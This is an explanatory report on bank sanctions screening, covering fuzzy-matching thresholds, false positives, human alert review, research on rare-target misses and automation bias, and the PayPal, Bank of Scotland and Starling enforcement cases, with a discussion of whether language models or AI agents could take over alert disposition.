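# Sanctions screening: why people review the alerts and how far AI agents can take over

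## How sanctions screening works and why people review the alerts

Economic sanctions are legal restrictions on dealings with particular states, organisations and people. Many of them work through lists: once an authority lists a person, company or ship, banks and payment firms in its jurisdiction may not move that party's money. Sanctions screening is how those firms check whether a listed party is a customer or is sending or receiving a payment. Software compares names with the lists and raises an alert when a name is similar enough to a listed one. A person then decides whether both names refer to the same party.

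*Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) names four authorities behind the sanctions lists: the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the UN Security Council and the European Union. OFAC chooses whom to sanction and keeps its own lists, the best known of which is the List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons, or SDN List. In the UK, the Foreign Office has kept the single UK Sanctions List since January 2026, while OFSI implements and enforces the financial measures (OFAC and OFSI, *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities*, 2026). UN sanctions apply to banks through the national laws that implement them. The lists overlap a good deal. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, combined the UK and EU lists and found 7,103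 entries for individuals with a date of birth and a name in Latin script, covering 5,296 different people.

The US term is "blocking" property and the UK term is "freezing" it. In both cases, nobody under the jurisdiction may transfer or deal in the designated person's assets, and whoever holds them must keep them where they are and tell the authority. US sanctions apply to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, everyone inside the country, US companies and their foreign branches, and any transaction that passes through the United States. A payment between two foreign firms therefore falls under OFAC's rules if it goes through a US bank. UK law similarly applies to UK persons and to activity with a UK connection.

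### One customer, from list update to frozen account

Suppose a bank in Chicago has a customer named Tarek Selmani, and OFAC then adds "SELMANI, Tariq" to the SDN List, with a birth date of 14 March 1978, a nationality and a passport number. Both the customer and the entry are invented, but real entries look much like this and often give several spellings. OFAC lists one Iraqi man both as Abdullah Nadhim Luaibi Al Ameri and as Abdallah Nazim Luaybi Al Amiri. Arabic names commonly have several equally acceptable transliterations (spellings in another script).

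The bank has to load the new entry quickly. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, wants targeted financial sanctions applied "without delay". In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, has assessed more than 150 of them since February 2022. About two-thirds of the firms in its proactive work applied list updates within a day of notification, according to its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026).

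Next the software normalises the names so that differences in formatting do not affect the comparison. It converts them to lower case, strips accents and punctuation, and puts the parts in one order. The entry becomes "tariq selmani" and the customer "tarek selmani". This step can fail without anyone noticing. The FCA found systems in which a title left in the name field lowered the score below the alert threshold, systems that excluded one-word names by default, and systems that produced no alert for very long names because they exceeded a character limit.

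The software then uses fuzzy matching to score how similar two strings are. One of the oldest measures, Levenshtein distance or edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. "Tariq" becomes "Tarek" with two substitutions. The full names are 13 characters long, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 2/13, or 84.6 on a scale of 100. The Chicago bank has set its threshold at 80, so the software raises an alert.

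A level 1 analyst opens the alert and compares the customer with the whole list entry. Banks write policies for this step. Under the one Huyut used in his experiment, the analyst may clear the alert only on clear evidence that the customer is somebody else, meaning that the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the entry or his name differs from every name and alias there. Spelling variants, transliterations, changed word order and dropped middle names count as the same name. A small slip in the date, such as a year off by one with the same day and month, does not count as a conflict, and a different nationality alone is not enough to clear the alert. The bank's record gives Tarek Selmani's date of birth as 14 March 1979, which is only a year off the date on the entry, and Tarek is an ordinary spelling of Tariq, so the analyst escalates the alert.

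The level 2 investigator has more time and may search more widely. In its guidance on checking an alert, which it rewrote on 9 September 2026, OFAC suggests gathering documents from the parties, such as a birth certificate or driver's licence, and comparing every detail of the listing with what the bank knows. In this case, the passport number in the account-opening file matches the one on the list. The investigator still has to check whether a licence or an exemption permits the dealing. None does, so the bank blocks the account and moves the money to a segregated, interest-bearing account from which only OFAC can authorise withdrawals. The bank has 10 business days to report the blocking and must keep the records for at least 10 years.

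Payments go through the same stages, but with less information and less time. A payment message may contain little more than a name and a line of free text. Of the firms that told the FCA they screen payments, nearly six in ten do so in real time, while the sender and receiver wait. An American bank rejects a payment instead of blocking it if the payment breaches sanctions but no blocked person has an interest in it. This can happen when a payment involves a sanctioned region, for example.

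### What a lower threshold buys

If the Chicago bank had set its threshold at 90, Tarek Selmani would have kept his account. The table also includes two invented customers, Tarif and Karim, who have nothing to do with the list entry. They share only its family name, because Tarif and Karim are different names from Tariq.

| Customer | Edits to reach "Tariq Selmani" | Score | Alert at 90? | Alert at 80? |
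|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarif Selmani (innocent) | 1 | 92.3 | yes | yes |
| Tarek Selmani (designated) | 2 | 84.6 | no | yes |
| Karim Selmani (innocent) | 2 | 84.6 | no | yes |

At a threshold of 90, the bank gets one alert, a false positive, and misses the designated person. Lowering the threshold to 80 catches him but also flags Karim. No threshold on this measure can separate Tarek from Karim, since their scores are identical. Jaro-Winkler, another standard measure, does somewhat better. It gives extra weight to agreement at the start of a string, so it ranks Tarek above Karim, but it also ranks Tarif above both. String measures compare only characters, so they can't account for Tarek and Tariq being spellings of the same Arabic name while Tarif is a different name.

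Users of commercial tools face the same choice. LexisNexis' *OFAC & Other Watch Lists Search* gives an example in which a search for Osama bin Laden returns that spelling with a score of 1.000 and "Usama" with 0.935. A bank that set the threshold at 95 would miss the second spelling; the product's default is 84. In OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm*, one matcher has a default threshold of 0.7. The products use different formulas, so a score of 84 in one may not be equivalent to 84 in another. OFAC's public search tool combines Jaro-Winkler with Soundex, which compares how words sound. Users set the tool's threshold with a slider, and OFAC does not recommend a setting.

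The FCA ran test names through firms' screening systems. When the test name matched the sanctions list exactly, 90% of the alerts identified the right sanctioned party. With minor spelling variations, the figure was 75%. Firms can respond to results like these by improving the matching or, more quickly, by lowering the threshold for an alert. According to FTI Consulting's *Beyond Speculation* (2026), poor payment data and regulatory pressure have led to thresholds so low that false positives overwhelm the teams who review them.

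### How many alerts are false

The commonly quoted false positive rate is about 99%, but it deserves some caution because it tends to come from companies that sell products to reduce false positives. The Paypers, a trade news site, reports one such estimate from Global Screening Services, a British vendor of screening technology. According to the vendor, firms screen more than 40 billion cross-border transactions a year, and almost 99% of those flagged for investigation are false positives. The report gives no method for the estimate. Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, writes that alerts are "almost all false positives", also without a count, and OFAC says only that many are.

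The FCA's returns are better evidence, though they count firms rather than alerts. Among firms with automated or repeat screening, 95% had found no true matches among their clients since 2022, and 98% had found none in their payments. At a firm that found no true matches, every alert the reviewers resolved correctly was false, so 99% may be too low for the typical firm. It could be too high for a large international bank with Russian or Iranian business. The false positive rate also describes only the alerts that were raised, and a badly configured system can have a low one because it raises hardly any alerts.

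### The case for manual review

OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) notes that software flags transactions with no real link to OFAC's sanctions targets, and that "this is where human intervention becomes critical". OFAC does not argue for this claim, but there is a good argument for it.

Firms screen under strict liability, which means that a firm is liable for a breach whether or not it intended the breach or knew of it. The National Law Review's *OFAC and OFSI Publish Joint Guidance on US and UK Sanctions* explains that this standard applies to civil liability in the US and, for breaches after 15 June 2022, in the UK. For earlier UK breaches, OFSI had to show that the firm knew or had reasonable cause to suspect it was in breach. The maximum US civil penalty under the main sanctions statute is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction,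 according to Mondaq's *OFAC Creates Unified Sanctions Penalties Regulations*. OFAC halves the base penalty for firms that report themselves. Strict liability makes a missed match expensive and removes the excuse of an honest mistake, but it does not by itself favour people over machines, because the bank is in breach whether an analyst or a program wrongly clears Tarek Selmani.

A false alert costs the bank far less than a missed match. Suppose that a careful review costs $50 and always gives the right answer, and that a miss costs $377,700. (The $50 is invented, and $377,700 is the basic maximum penalty, not a typical one.) Closing an alert unread saves money only if the chance of a true match is below 50/377,700, or about 1 in 7,500. If 99% of alerts are false, the chance is 1 in 100, so closing an alert unread would cost $3,777 on average, against $50 for reviewing it. If the penalty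 were a tenth as large, the average cost would still be about $378. The 99% figure, which vendors quote as evidence of waste, is therefore a reason to make reviews cheaper rather than skip them, provided that the cheaper reviews are nearly as reliable.

The argument for human review is that someone has to weigh the evidence, because no fixed set of rules gives the answer. The history of OFAC's guidance supports this. The old version read like a flow chart. If only the last name matched, the match was not valid, and if several details matched, the bank was to call OFAC's hotline. In the September 2026 version, OFAC asks firms to consider how much of the listed person's information agrees with the customer's. It warns that an identical address may mean little, because many businesses can share one, and suggests checking photographs when the listed person is a public figure. Firms with a close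 match must look for anything that rules it out. OFAC says it does not confirm matches or false positives, so firms have to decide. Customer data are also often too incomplete for a rule to settle whether a match is real. The FCA found records with missing, incomplete or placeholder dates of birth, so a rule that compares dates would not work on them.

The firm must also be able to explain its decisions afterwards. OFAC wants records of the steps the firm took and the information it relied on, and can demand to see them. An analyst can write down why she cleared an alert and answer questions about it a year later. FTI Consulting, which advises firms on adopting AI, says sanctions teams have taken up predictive models less than fraud prevention teams have, partly because a model's output is hard to explain. Language models write fluent explanations, but FTI acknowledges that these may not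 reflect how the model reached its answer.

Finally, someone has to review alerts before banks freeze accounts, to protect innocent customers. If banks acted on alerts alone, and if the vendors' estimate is right, 99 of every 100 people affected would be innocent, most of them flagged because they have a common name. From July 2027, EU law will require meaningful human intervention in some automated decisions about customers, including decisions to refuse or end a business relationship.

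The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that people review alerts carefully. The FCA lists wrongly resolved alerts among the common causes of suspected breaches, and describes analysts at a wholesale bank who skipped mandatory escalation because of pressure to meet internal targets. At a firm that has found no true match since 2022, an analyst hired after that date has never seen one. Review is also slow. Only about 44% of firms resolve name alerts within one working day on average, and more than a quarter take three to five days, during which an innocent customer may be waiting for her money. The argument therefore establishes that somebody or something must weigh the evidence carefully and leave a record of doing so, but whether only people can do that is an empirical question.

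The question is also narrower than the phrase "human review" suggests. A bank that screens 300,000 customers against the 7,103 entries in Huyut's combined list has about two billion pairs of names to compare. Software already rules out almost all of those pairs, with no analyst involved and usually no written reason. If Tarek Selmani's score had fallen below the threshold, software would have let him through, and nobody would have called that autonomous decision-making. The dispute is about the small remainder that score above the threshold, and about the decision to clear or escalate those alerts, which the trade calls disposition.

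### Rules, scores, language models and agents

Four quite different things go by the name of automation here, and they would treat Tarek Selmani's alert differently.

A fixed rule is a written condition, such as "clear the alert unless the dates of birth are identical". That rule would clear Tarek, a designated person whose recorded year of birth is off by one. A better rule would tolerate small errors and escalate his alert. Rules give the same answer every time and anyone can read them, so their mistakes are easy to trace, but they cannot handle situations their author did not foresee.

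A machine-learning score comes from a model trained on past alerts and reviewers' decisions about them. It estimates how an alert is likely to be resolved, whereas the fuzzy score measures how alike two names look. Someone must still choose a cut-off. The model also learns from any alerts that reviewers wrongly cleared, and a firm with no true match since 2022 has no recent example to train it on.

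In a single call to a language model, the bank sends text and gets text back. Huyut gave each model the written policy, the customer's record and the full list entry, and asked for separate judgments on the name and the date, a decision and a reason. Such a model can recognise Tarek as a form of Tariq, which no edit distance can. How reliably models do this, and how often they clear someone they should have escalated, has to be measured. A single call cannot retrieve the customer's passport, so if the record has no date of birth, the model must decide without one.

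An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases and search. Given Tarek's alert, it might notice the one-year discrepancy, open the account file, read the passport number, compare it with the list and write up the case for level 2. This is much closer to what the investigator did. FTI Consulting expects agents to gather missing information in this way and send doubtful cases to people, though in February 2026 it said their adoption was still at an early stage. Each additional step also adds a chance of error. The agent may open the file of another Selmani, or treat a search result about a namesake as evidence.

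The consequences of such an error depend on what the bank lets the agent do. In a recommend-only arrangement, the agent proposes clearing the alert, and a person must confirm before it closes. With autonomous closure, the agent clears some alerts itself, so if it wrongly clears Tarek's alert, his next payment goes out.

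## PayPal: reviewers who dismissed correct alerts

Human reviewers can also dismiss correct alerts. In 2009 and 2013, PayPal's staff cleared six correct alerts on a customer named Kursad Zafer Cire, who went on using his account for about three and a half years. The US State Department had designated him on 12 January 2009 under an order aimed at people who help spread weapons of mass destruction. Law360's *Compliance Takeaways From PayPal's OFAC Settlement* says he had been involved in the network through which the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology. When PayPal settled the case in March 2015, OFAC published the *Settlement Agreement*, which gives the reasons for the reviewers' decisions, and *Enforcement Information for March 25, 2015*, which gives the dates.

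### Seven alerts on one account

PayPal told OFAC that its screening filter was not "working properly" when the State Department designated Cire. The filter raised no alert on him for about six months, then flagged his account seven times.

| Date of alert | What the reviewer did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2009 | Cleared it without requesting information | Thought the alert was there to confirm the customer's name and address |
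| 3 September 2009 | Cleared it without requesting information | A colleague had cleared the previous alert, so this one looked like a duplicate |
| 21 October 2009 | Same | Same |
| 24 October 2009 | Same | Same |
| 16 November 2009 | Same | Same |
| 14 February 2013 | Restricted the account, obtained a passport copy, then cleared the alert | Apparently misunderstood why the filter had flagged the account |
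| 3 April 2013 | Blocked the account and reported it | |

A different employee handled each of the first five alerts. The reasons come from the investigation, partly from PayPal's own explanations. OFAC does not quote any notes that reviewers wrote at the time.

OFAC counted 136 transactions totaling $7,091.77 on the account between 20 October 2009 and 1 April 2013. The first two alerts came before any of these transactions, so either of the first two reviewers could have prevented them all. OFAC lists no alert between November 2009 and February 2013 and does not explain the gap. PayPal introduced a new system for screening live payments in April 2013, the month of the block, but OFAC does not say whether that system raised the seventh alert.

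PayPal's six reviews were a weaker safeguard than six independent reviews would have been, because the reviewers' errors were linked. If each reviewer had a 10% chance of clearing a true match, and their errors were independent, all six would make the mistake once in a million cases. But the second through fifth reviewers relied on earlier decisions, and the first of those decisions was based on no evidence. One misunderstanding in July therefore accounts for five of the six wrong decisions.

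The sixth is harder to understand, because the reviewer followed the procedure and the passport showed the same date and place of birth as the list entry. The evidence was clearer than in the invented case of Tarek Selmani, whose recorded year of birth was off by one. But the reviewer didn't know why the filter had flagged the account, and so drew the wrong conclusion from the passport. Better judgment about names would not have helped. PayPal's software might have prevented the mistake if it had required the reviewer to enter both dates of birth and say whether they matched before closing the alert.

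### How OFAC set the penalty

PayPal paid $7,658,300 to settle 486 apparent violations worth about $43,934, without admitting or denying them. The 350 transactions unrelated to Cire involved Cuba, Iran, Sudan or two organisations that the US had designated as terrorist. PayPal had processed them because it did not screen payments in progress, though many contained obvious terms such as "Tehran" or "Khartoum".

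OFAC starts from a base penalty and then adjusts it. PayPal's base penalty was $17,018,443, of which $17,000,000 came from Cire's account. That is $125,000 for each transaction on the account, and the average transaction was worth $52. The other 350 transactions together added about $18,443. OFAC classed only the violations on Cire's account as egregious. It blamed both the filter's early failure and the six wrong decisions, and it called PayPal's conduct particularly reckless from 3 September 2009, when a reviewer cleared the second alert. The penalty therefore reflects both the filter's failure and human error, but the correct alerts that staff ignored made PayPal's position much worse. OFAC also gave the company credit for reporting itself, which PayPal stressed in its statement to the press, according to Associated Press' *PayPal to pay $7.7M in sanctions violations settlement* (2015).

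The case shows how review can fail, but we can't tell from it how often that happens. OFAC does not say how many alerts these employees handled or how many they got right, and correctly handled alerts don't lead to settlements. In related experiments over the past two decades, psychologists have tested how well people find something that is almost never there.

### Why people miss rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing learn to stop looking sooner. Analysts who review alerts face the same temptation, because if 99% of alerts are false, an analyst who clears every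 alert without reading it is right 99% of the time.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, questioned this explanation. They had 20 adults look for a tool among 3 to 18 objects, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10% of the tools when half the displays held one and 31% when only 2% did. With the key, they missed 4% and 10% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit. Each group had only ten people, who each saw just 20 tools when tools were rare, so the experiment cannot rule out a smaller effect of rarity that remains when people can correct their answers.

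Evidence from mammography suggests that haste isn't the whole explanation, because radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Fleck and Mitroff had expected radiologists to avoid this problem because they work more slowly, spending 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the single session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

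Alert review differs from visual search, though, because the software has already put two records side by side. It is closer to checking whether two faces or two fingerprints belong to the same person, and studies of that kind of task disagree on whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, described in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. But two other studies found no significant difference, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Professional experience doesn't seem to solve the problem, since *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals also failed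 to detect rare fake IDs.

True matches are also rarer at many firms than targets were in most of these experiments. In the closest comparison, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Rarity probably makes analysts miss more true matches too, since PayPal's reviewers also behaved like people who expected every alert to be false. But analysts have more time than the players, a written policy and an instruction to escalate when in doubt, so the game doesn't show that they miss 73% of designated persons.

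Attempts to reduce the effect have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including forcing people to wait before answering and filming them while they work. Having two people do each search has helped in some experiments but not in others. Becker and his colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays, and added 50 extra displays. For 50 students, the extra displays all contained a T and were mixed in at random. The other 52 saw theirs in one batch halfway through, and only half of that batch contained a T. After each extra display, the students learned whether it had contained a T and where. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did in a session without the extra ones. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the gain for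 each kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. A bank that planted known matches among its alerts might see a similar gain, but planting only Russian names might do little to help reviewers catch Arabic ones.

### When the software also suggests the answer

In the PayPal case, the software's alerts were correct and the reviewers overruled them, so the case is not explained by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Automation bias becomes a greater danger when an agent only recommends decisions and an analyst makes them. Because most alerts are false, most of the agent's proposals to clear an alert will be correct, and the analyst learns from experience that agreeing is safe.

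Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people treat a language model's advice in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants. Working alone or with access to a chatbot, participants solved problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. They didn't know that Shaw and Nave had programmed the chatbot to give either the right answer or a confident-sounding wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). People working alone got about 46% right. The figure rose to 71% with correct advice and fell to about 31% with wrong advice, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat hardly distinguished good advice from bad, following over 90% of the correct advice and about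 80% of the wrong advice. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it was wrong.

A finding about doubt may matter more for alert review. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people given AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Escalation is an analyst's way of saying "I don't know", so an agent's confident proposal to clear an alert might discourage the analyst from escalating a doubtful case, even though the policy requires it. Effort probably adds to the problem. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, and they were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Confirming that an alert is false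 may take one click, while escalating it means writing up a case.

These participants were not specialists, but doctors show similar weaknesses. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, language-model suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the model's output was biased. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older kind of test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The review found no study that directly tested whether generative models make automation bias worse than earlier software did.

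*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was not a language model. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. This is lower than Shaw and Nave's 80% partly because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right or agreed with the expert, so experts must have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice. But the experts had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them less likely to accept it when it was wrong. A bank could copy this by hiding the agent's proposal until the analyst has recorded her own view, though that would give up much of the time saved.

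The researchers made wrong advice common in all of these experiments, unlike in an analyst's work. The radiologists, for example, received it for 12 of their 40 test mammograms. Suppose that 1% of alerts are true matches and that an agent wrongly proposes clearing 2% of those. An analyst who reviews 50 alerts a day will then see one dangerous proposal in 5,000 alerts, or one every 100 working days. If she catches a fifth of them, as Shaw and Nave's figure would suggest, her review lowers the miss rate from 2% to 1.6%. She may do much better, because she can check the dates of birth on her screen, whereas the test problems were designed to mislead. She may also do worse, because she will so rarely find anything wrong. And if she can overrule the agent when it proposes escalation, she can add misses of her own, as PayPal's reviewers did with their filter.

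### Does requiring a human reviewer make a system safer?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that human oversight often doesn't work and that requiring it can do harm. He examined 41 policy documents, from laws to guidance. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a result, which includes an analyst confirming an agent's proposals.

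Green first argues that such oversight rarely works. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion helps less than one might hope, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police using live facial recognition, for instance, judged its matches correct at three times the actual rate. Their task closely resembles sanctions screening, though they accepted false matches, while PayPal's reviewers rejected true ones. Meaningful oversight is supposed to mean that reviewers understand the system and weigh all the evidence, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong.

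He also concludes from this that officials who believe a person will catch the errors may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected. When the system then causes harm, the blame falls on the reviewer, who had the least say in how it works. A bank could make the same mistake by accepting an agent with a 2% miss rate because an analyst confirms each decision, without finding out how many of the agent's errors the analyst catches.

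The argument is stronger against untested oversight than against oversight in general. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions, and a bank can change all three. A reviewer who catches only a fifth of an agent's misses still makes the system safer, as long as she adds fewer misses than she catches and nobody lowers the standard for the agent because she is there.

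Green's point about blame also applies less well to banks. Under strict liability, the firm is responsible for the breach, whoever made the decision. OFAC penalised PayPal rather than the six reviewers, and treated managers' and supervisors' knowledge of the conduct as an aggravating factor. This liability gives the firm a reason to care whether its reviewers are good, but no information about how good they are.

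Green would keep both algorithms and human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm, including evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. Public approval makes sense for a government agency but is hard to imagine for a bank's alert queue. The requirement for evidence could easily apply to banks too, though it is difficult to meet for sanctions review.

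### How often do sanctions analysts err?

A bank needs to know what share of true matches its analysts wrongly clear. OFAC's account of PayPal covers only one customer, so it can't be used to estimate that share. Huyut compared language models with fixed rules and included no human reviewers, so his experiment can't measure the share either, or show whether a model would miss more designated persons than the analyst it might replace. The miss rates for tools, tumours and faces vary too much from one task to another to be used instead.

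A bank can't tell from its ordinary records how often its analysts clear true matches. If they have dealt with five true matches in four years and escalated all five, their real miss rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence. Any true matches they missed are also hard to find, because a wrongly cleared alert looks like any other false positive until someone reopens it. Measuring how often a second reviewer agrees with the first, or how often an AI agent agrees with past analysts, doesn't help either, because both can make the same mistake. PayPal's second reviewer agreed with the first's decision to clear Cire, and an agent that had learned to agree with them would have cleared him too.

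To measure how often analysts dismiss true matches, a bank has to plant some it knows are true, without telling the analysts which they are. It needs many of them, because even if analysts escalate all of 30 planted matches, the miss rate could still be almost 10%. If they escalate all of 300, the bank can be 95% confident that the miss rate for matches of that kind is below 1%.

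## Bank of Scotland and Starling: software that raised no alert

PayPal's filter flagged Cire seven times, so its staff had several chances to stop him. Reviewers can't stop a customer if the software raises no alert, as happened at two British banks. Bank of Scotland's software failed to recognise a designated person under a different spelling of his name. For five and a half years, Starling Bank screened its customers against about 1% of the people on the UK list.

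### A different spelling on the passport

On 6 February 2023, a man whom the UK had designated in 2020 opened a current account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland, which belongs to Lloyds Banking Group. OFSI fined the bank in November 2025 and published its reasons in January 2026. Its notice, *Imposition of Monetary Penalty*, doesn't name the customer, but RTÉ's *Lloyds-owned Bank of Scotland fined for breaching UK's Russia sanctions* reports that a source told Reuters he was Dmitrii Ovsyannikov, a former governor of Sevastopol in Russian-occupied Crimea. In April 2025 Ovsyannikov received a 40-month prison sentence for breaching sanctions and money laundering, partly through a Halifax account. The judge's sentencing remarks, Cockerill (2025), in *R -v- Dmitrii Ovsiannikov and Alexei Ovsiannikow*, give some of the background.

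| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 February | His removal from the EU list takes effect. He opens the account with a new British passport, and the software raises no sanctions alert. |
| 7 February | A separate screening system for politically exposed persons flags him. He asks the Foreign Office to review his UK designation. |
| 8 February | His wife sends him £1,000. |
| 20 February | A reviewer looks at the alert and wrongly concludes that the UK has removed him from its list too. |
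| 20 to 24 February | Another £75,000 arrives. |
| 24 February | The bank discovers that he is designated while investigating a related account, and restricts his account. |
| 10 March | Lloyds tells OFSI about a potential breach, and discloses it formally six days later. |

The bank processed 24 payments totalling £77,383.39. Four of them brought £76,000 into the account, and the other 20 took out £1,383.39.

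The first name on the passport had one changed letter and one extra letter, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one changed letter. OFSI notes that the changed letters are common equivalents when people write Russian names in English. It doesn't print the two spellings, but "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" and "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov" would fit its description. On the edit-distance measure used for Tarek Selmani, those two names score 84.2, close to his 84.6, so a threshold of 80 would catch the match but a threshold of 90 would miss it. If the list entry had a 12-letter middle name and the software compared the full strings, the score would be below 60. OFSI doesn't say what measure or threshold Lloyds used. It attributes the failure to the changed letters and to a list that lacked alternative spellings.

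Such spelling variation is common. Cockerill's remarks contain three spellings of the family's surname, Ovsiannikov, Ovsiannikow and Owsjanikow, for different relatives. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Sentencing* (2025) spells the defendant's own surname in two ways on one page. The defendant opened the account in his own name with a genuine passport, and Cockerill found no attempt to disguise the transfers. The software therefore missed an ordinary difference in spelling, which should be easier to catch than deliberate evasion.

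### What the reviewer got wrong

Lloyds already had the passport spelling in the commercial list it used to screen for politically exposed persons (PEPs), people whose public office makes them a higher risk for corruption. It had no commercial list for sanctions screening, so the same name raised a PEP alert but no sanctions alert.

The PEP review began 13 days after the alert. The reviewer searched for negative news about the customer and correctly identified him as a designated person, which is usually the difficult part of reviewing an alert, but got his legal status wrong. In October 2022, the EU's General Court had allowed his appeal against his EU designation, but the judgment did not affect the UK list. Checking his entry on that list would have settled the matter. An AI agent that relied on news reports could make the same mistake, so a bank would need to make it check the current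 list before drawing a conclusion.

Cockerill writes that the bank opened the account in error, apparently because employees assumed that the EU decision also applied in the UK, but OFSI says that assumption was made in the review two weeks later. OFSI's version is probably more reliable on this point, because OFSI was investigating the bank's controls, while Cockerill was sentencing the customer.

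Only £1,000 had reached the account before 20 February, so a correct decision that day could have kept out most of the money. By the sums involved, the reviewer's error mattered more than the software's. But the bank reviewed the account only because the customer had held public office. A designated businessman whose name was spelled in the same two ways would probably have raised no alert of either kind.

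### The penalty and OFSI's advice

OFSI first proposed a penalty of £175,000, then reduced it to £160,000 after hearing from Lloyds. Both figures included a 50% discount for prompt voluntary disclosure, without which the final penalty would have been £320,000. The legal maximum was £1 million. OFSI has since capped the combined discount for disclosure and cooperation at 30%, according to its *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026). Under that cap, the bank would have paid at least £224,000.

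OFSI's first recommendation is to enrich the official sanctions list by adding spellings and other details to its entries. OFSI doesn't require firms to buy a commercial list, but it expects those with greater exposure to sanctions to buy one or improve the official list themselves. It treated Lloyds' failure to do either as an aggravating factor, particularly because the group already held the relevant spelling and still had no commercial list for an extended period after the breach. But when the FCA tested firms' screening systems, it found errors and omissions in lists supplied by vendors.

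The second recommendation is to tell staff exactly when to escalate. Lloyds' training required them to escalate sanctions breaches and queries, but its instructions for PEP reviews didn't explicitly tell them to pass every potential sanctions connection to a sanctions team. A reviewer who believes that the sanctions have ended may see no breach or query to escalate. An explicit rule would have required the reviewer to pass on the case anyway, and a specialist could have caught the mistake. OFSI later advised that staff also need to know whom to contact and how.

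OFSI also criticised the bank's training, which was out of date and didn't cover the increased risk from Russia sanctions after 2022. It counted this against the bank without showing that better training would have prevented the mistake.

Lloyds called the case a "one-off, isolated matter", RTÉ reports. The breach may have been isolated, but the weakness behind it is less likely to have been, because the software applied its matching rules to other customers too and could have missed other Russian names with similar changes. OFSI doesn't say whether Lloyds went back to look for them.

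### Starling: 39 names out of 3,088

Starling, a British app-based bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. Its screening failure was much larger than Bank of Scotland's. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that, because of a misconfiguration, Starling screened individual customers only against listed people with UK citizenship or residency, who were 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list. The fault lasted from 20 July 2017 until Starling discovered it on 30 January 2023.

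Starling found the problem during a review of its whole sanctions screening process, which its compliance and risk staff had begun that month. They discovered that the system had raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers since 1 July 2022. A bank with millions of customers should expect some false positives, so seven months without an alert was a strong sign that something was wrong. But Starling didn't track the number of alerts, and it had no record of ever testing or calibrating the system.

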